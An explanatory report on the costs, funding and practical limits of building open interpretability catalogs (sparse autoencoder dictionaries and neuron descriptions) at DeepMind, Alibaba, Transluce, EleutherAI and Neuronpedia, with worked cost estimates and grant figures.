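Nonprofit labs can afford to describe every neuron in a small model, or to write untested labels for tens of millions of features. Testing that many labels would cost more than the grants these groups are known to have received. For most releases, salaries probably cost more than computing, and a catalog also requires some things that labs can't buy.

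### Who trains and who labels

The largest sets of open dictionaries come from organizations with a lot of hardware. Google DeepMind trained both Gemma Scope releases, Alibaba's Qwen Team trained Qwen-Scope, and OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University, trained Llama Scope. Nonprofits have done much of the labeling and hosting. EleutherAI labeled part of the first Gemma Scope, and Neuronpedia hosts pages for Llama Scope and Gemma Scope 2.

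Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind gave cost as a reason for releasing their dictionaries, writing that research applications outside industry are "limited by the high cost of training a comprehensive suite of SAEs". They contrast dictionaries with two cheaper methods, steering vectors (directions added to a model's activations to change its behavior) and probes (small classifiers trained on the activations).

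The earlier estimates support their statement about comprehensive suites only for the largest ones. Training all of Gemma Scope would cost at least $250,000, but training Llama Scope could cost as little as $33,300, which a nonprofit could raise. The nonprofit would also need engineers who can keep such a run going, and Lieberum and colleagues describe their own project as a significant engineering challenge.

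### Transluce

In October 2024, Choi and colleagues released the neuron descriptions and the weights of an 8B explainer. They said the simulator and its training code would follow, and Transluce has since put the simulator on Hugging Face. The lab also built an "observability interface" that shows users the described neurons behind a model's behavior and lets them steer that behavior by changing groups of neurons. Its AI linter groups the neurons relevant to a user's question, although Choi and colleagues say the groups are sometimes uninformative.

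Transluce published the descriptions written by GPT-4o mini because its own 8B explainer would have been slower on the GPUs the lab had. Choi and colleagues don't say that the 8B model was too expensive. By the earlier estimate, it could have read the prompts for less than a quarter of what OpenAI charged, so Transluce seems to have paid extra to finish sooner. Reading the prompts would have taken about 31 hours on the 64 GPUs used for scoring, plus the time to write the descriptions. The lab may have needed those GPUs for other work, or its software may have been slower than the estimate assumes.

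Transluce could publish the descriptions written by its fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, but not the model itself, because OpenAI does not release the weights of such models. Training Llama-3.1-8B on those descriptions gave the lab an explainer it could release.

It is hard to tell how much of Transluce's budget went to the catalog's $21,125 computing bill. In an unofficial copy of its *Our Purpose* page, Transluce thanks Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures for their support but gives no amounts. On Manifund, a website for charitable grants, the account of Jacob Steinhardt, one of the catalog's authors, shows $40,250 in donations to the lab, nearly twice the computing bill. Those donations came too late to have paid for the catalog, because the appeal that raised them, Manifund's *Transluce*, mentions Claude 4, a family of Anthropic models from 2025.

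A grant for similar research gives a better idea of what the staff might have cost. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, also directs donations on Manifund, including $55,000 for four to six months of independent research on improving dictionaries. If that paid for one person, a month of work cost roughly $9,000 to $14,000. Two months' work by the catalog's six authors would then have cost $110,000 to $165,000, or five to eight times as much as the computing.

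Transluce's priorities may also explain why it doesn't seem to have made a second catalog. In its Manifund appeal, the lab lists systems for monitoring AI agents and testing their behavior before it mentions interpreting their inner workings. A lab with limited staff could reasonably decide that another set of neuron descriptions is less useful than a new tool for evaluating agents.

### EleutherAI

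Paulo and colleagues released their labeling library, delphi, and the descriptions they produced with it. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, funded the work, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided computing.

Donated computing matters here because the explainer was an open model that EleutherAI could run itself. The released labels for Gemma Scope cover dictionaries with 6.9 million features. At about 1,680 tokens per feature, processing all the prompts with Llama 3.1 70B would take about 3,600 A100 hours at the speed assumed for training dictionaries. Renting the GPUs would cost about $6,500, which a lab with donated machines wouldn't have to pay.

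Testing all 6.9 million labels would have cost much more, about $87,000 at the prices Paulo and colleagues give for detection and fuzzing. Cost may have determined which dictionaries they labeled, but they don't say so.

EleutherAI also trains dictionaries, so the division of work between companies and nonprofits isn't strict. Its release for Llama-3.1-8B, which Neuronpedia lists next to Llama Scope, includes a dictionary of about 262,000 features on the MLP output of layer 23. That is twice as many features as the largest Llama Scope dictionaries have. Paulo and colleagues trained the Llama dictionaries on RedPajama-v2, the same public text they used to collect excerpts.

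By the earlier formula, training one dictionary of this width on 8 billion tokens would take

12 × 4,096 × 262,144 × 8 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁰ operations,

or about 230 A100 hours, which cost $410. Running the model up to layer 23 to supply the activations would add about $380. Covering one site in all 32 layers would cost around $13,600 with a shared pass of the model. Several widths, sites and sparsity levels would multiply this figure, and Gemma Scope has all of these.

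Small grants have also helped train open dictionaries. Nanda's list includes $4,000 for "Train great open-source sparse autoencoders". If the grant were spent entirely on GPUs at Transluce's price, it would pay for about 22 of the wide dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, not counting the cost of generating activations.

### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia has hosted descriptions of both neurons and dictionary features. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, says he started the site in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small, using data from OpenAI's project. He first tried to collect descriptions from volunteers through a game. Players wrote more than 10,000, and half scored higher than GPT-4's. That half equals only about one percent of the number needed to describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. In early 2024, Lin dropped the game to concentrate on tools for researchers.

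By March 2025, the site's public data covered 11 models, with more than 60 million features and other units, more than 50 million descriptions and over 3 billion recorded activations. Lin reports that the data takes up more than 4 terabytes. That averages about 67 kilobytes and 50 activations per unit. The total is tiny compared with the 20 pebibytes of activations that DeepMind stored to train Gemma Scope.

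Neuronpedia doesn't appear to have published what its data costs to store, serve or label. The following estimates use the prices from earlier sections:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Storing 4 terabytes for a year | $960 |
| Running one A100 for a year | $15,700 |
| Writing 50 million untested descriptions | $10,000 |
| Testing 50 million descriptions with detection and fuzzing | $630,000 |

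Storage is the smallest of these costs, though a searchable database costs more than the plain files priced here. Serving costs more than storage because the site has to run a model to show visitors which features their own text activates. One A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold a 27B model in 16-bit precision. Keeping that GPU available all year would cost about three quarters as much as describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B did.

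The only detailed budget is old. In Manifund's *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, Lin asked for $250,000 to run the site for a year. He budgeted $90,000 for taxes, $3,000 to $5,000 a month for servers and databases, $3,000 a month for contractors and other help, and the rest for his living costs. Servers and databases made up 14 to 24 percent of the budget, and Lin's taxes and living costs accounted for most of it. He was working more than 70 hours a week and doing all the coding himself.

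Lin has since closed that request because it no longer reflects the site's situation. When Lin made it, Neuronpedia was hosting data for GPT-2 Small, which can run without a GPU, and Lin warned that larger models would quickly become expensive. Hardware could be a larger share of costs today, although the site also has more people working on it.

The site has relied on a series of grants. Its money ran out in February 2024, and Lin paid the bills himself until the Long-Term Future Fund gave the project a grant. According to *Announcing Neuronpedia as a platform to accelerate research*, that grant covered one year and Lin was the project's full-time engineer and designer. Later that year, Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* listed $133,000 for Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. The money was to come from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder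 of Skype. *Decode*, the organization's donation page, shows that another charity, Ashgro, hosts the project and receives donations for it.

At $0.0128 per feature, the $133,000 grant would pay to write and test descriptions of about 10.4 million features, less than a third of those in Gemma Scope. The same amount would pay to label every feature in Gemma Scope almost 20 times without testing the labels. But the grant was for general support, so it also had to cover salaries and servers.

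In Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Decode Research also sought a grant specifically to produce 40 million dashboards for Gemma Scope, with automatic descriptions. A dashboard is a web page that shows the text excerpts that activate a feature most strongly, along with other data. The group had already made about 20 percent of the dashboards and planned to spend the entire grant on computing. It thought the project would probably fail only if something strange happened, such as a sudden tenfold rise in the price of computing.

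The Manifund page doesn't give the amount. At $200 per million, descriptions for the remaining 32 million features would cost about $6,400, and making the dashboards would cost extra. DeepMind left much of the labeling to a nonprofit, but Nanda, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it.

Decode Research, like EleutherAI, now publishes dictionaries as well as labels. Neuronpedia's Hugging Face profile shows a recent update to a set of dictionaries for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, published under Decode Research's name.

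### Paying again for each new model

Each newly trained model needs a new catalog. For the open models of 2025 and 2026, these projects come closest to covering every layer:

| Model | What the project covers | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes | Dictionaries at three sites and transcoders, every layer | Google DeepMind |
| Seven Qwen models | Residual-stream dictionaries, every layer | Qwen Team, Alibaba |
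| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Dictionaries at three sites, every layer | A separate project at Alibaba |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Transcoders and attention features | OpenMOSS |
| OpenAI's weight-sparse Python model | Descriptions of all MLP neurons and residual channels | Neuronpedia, with OpenAI |

Most of these are sets of units rather than finished catalogs. A dictionary can cover every layer, but some of its features may not have a label. Only the last project clearly has a description for every unit of the kinds it covers. No general-purpose model from these two years appears to have a published neuron catalog like Transluce's.

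OpenAI trained the Python model only on code and set most of its weights to zero to make it easier to interpret. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia's team labeled the model's MLP neurons and individual residual stream channels. As in Llama-3.1-8B, positive and negative activations both carry meaning. One neuron is most positive on the keyword "for" and most negative on the function "sorted", so each side needed its own label.

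The existing software did not work well on this model. Standard explainers produced labels such as "snippets of code", which fit almost all of the model's input, so the team wrote a new explainer for Python. Ordinary Python files also contained comments and names that the model had never learned, which made the strongest excerpts uninterpretable, so the team gathered excerpts from a simplified version of a public code collection instead. A price per label leaves out the staff time this work took. Lin and colleagues still warn that the release isn't fully validated.

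A lab that described every neuron in four new models a year, each the size of Llama-3.1-8B, would pay about $84,500 annually at Transluce's cost, or about $42,400 at the lower 2026 prices estimated earlier. Both amounts are well below the $250,000 that Lin requested to keep one small project going for a year, so a funded lab could afford to describe small models. It could not afford large ones, since describing every neuron in Llama-3.1-405B once would cost more than $300,000.

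The companies that train the dictionaries largely determine what it costs to label features. McDougall and colleagues believe Gemma Scope 2 is the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI lab. Labeling the 157 million features counted earlier would cost about $31,400 if the labels were untested, and about $2 million if they were tested with detection and fuzzing. The second amount is 15 times the 2024 recommendation for Decode Research. DeepMind released the dictionaries for free, but its choice of wider ones made the full set much more expensive to label.

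A nonprofit can avoid most of that cost by labeling features only on request. Old catalogs also remain useful for research on methods. For example, Arora and colleagues used Transluce's 2024 descriptions for the neuron circuits they published in 2026. Auditors of a newly released model can't use those descriptions, though, so the need for new catalogs depends on whether a lab wants to study interpretability or check the models people use.

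### Limits that money does not remove

Outsiders can't build a catalog for a model whose owner keeps the weights private, because they can't record its activations. Lieberum and colleagues note that some of the best-known work on dictionaries used proprietary models, which makes it harder for other researchers to build on. Even with enough funding, an outside lab couldn't collect new excerpts for OpenAI's GPT-4 dictionary or Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary without the owner's help.

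The training text can also be unavailable. DeepMind trained most of the Gemma Scope dictionaries on text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's training data, which Google hasn't released. EleutherAI had to use public substitutes, and its choice of text strongly affected how many features ever activated. Even a nonprofit that can pay to process more text has to guess which public text is closest to the original.

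Licenses have been less of an obstacle for these releases. DeepMind published the Gemma Scope dictionaries under a Creative Commons license that lets anyone reuse them with credit, and Neuronpedia offers its code and data under the permissive MIT license. But Gemma 2 has a separate license. Anyone who wants to collect new excerpts or test a label needs the model as well as the dictionaries, so they have to accept both licenses.

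Working with a company can also limit what a nonprofit feels free to disclose. When a Manifund staff member said the request for dashboard funding had little detail, Lin replied that he had worried about revealing things DeepMind wanted to keep private. He added more information after realizing that Gemma Scope was already public.

Lin says engineering time is the bottleneck for Neuronpedia's research collaborations. Each new kind of dictionary or experiment required changes to the site, and his team had to agree on them with the researchers and check the results. He hoped that publishing the code would let researchers do more of this themselves, but the team had to put most major changes to the site on hold for two months to clean up and document the code before releasing it.
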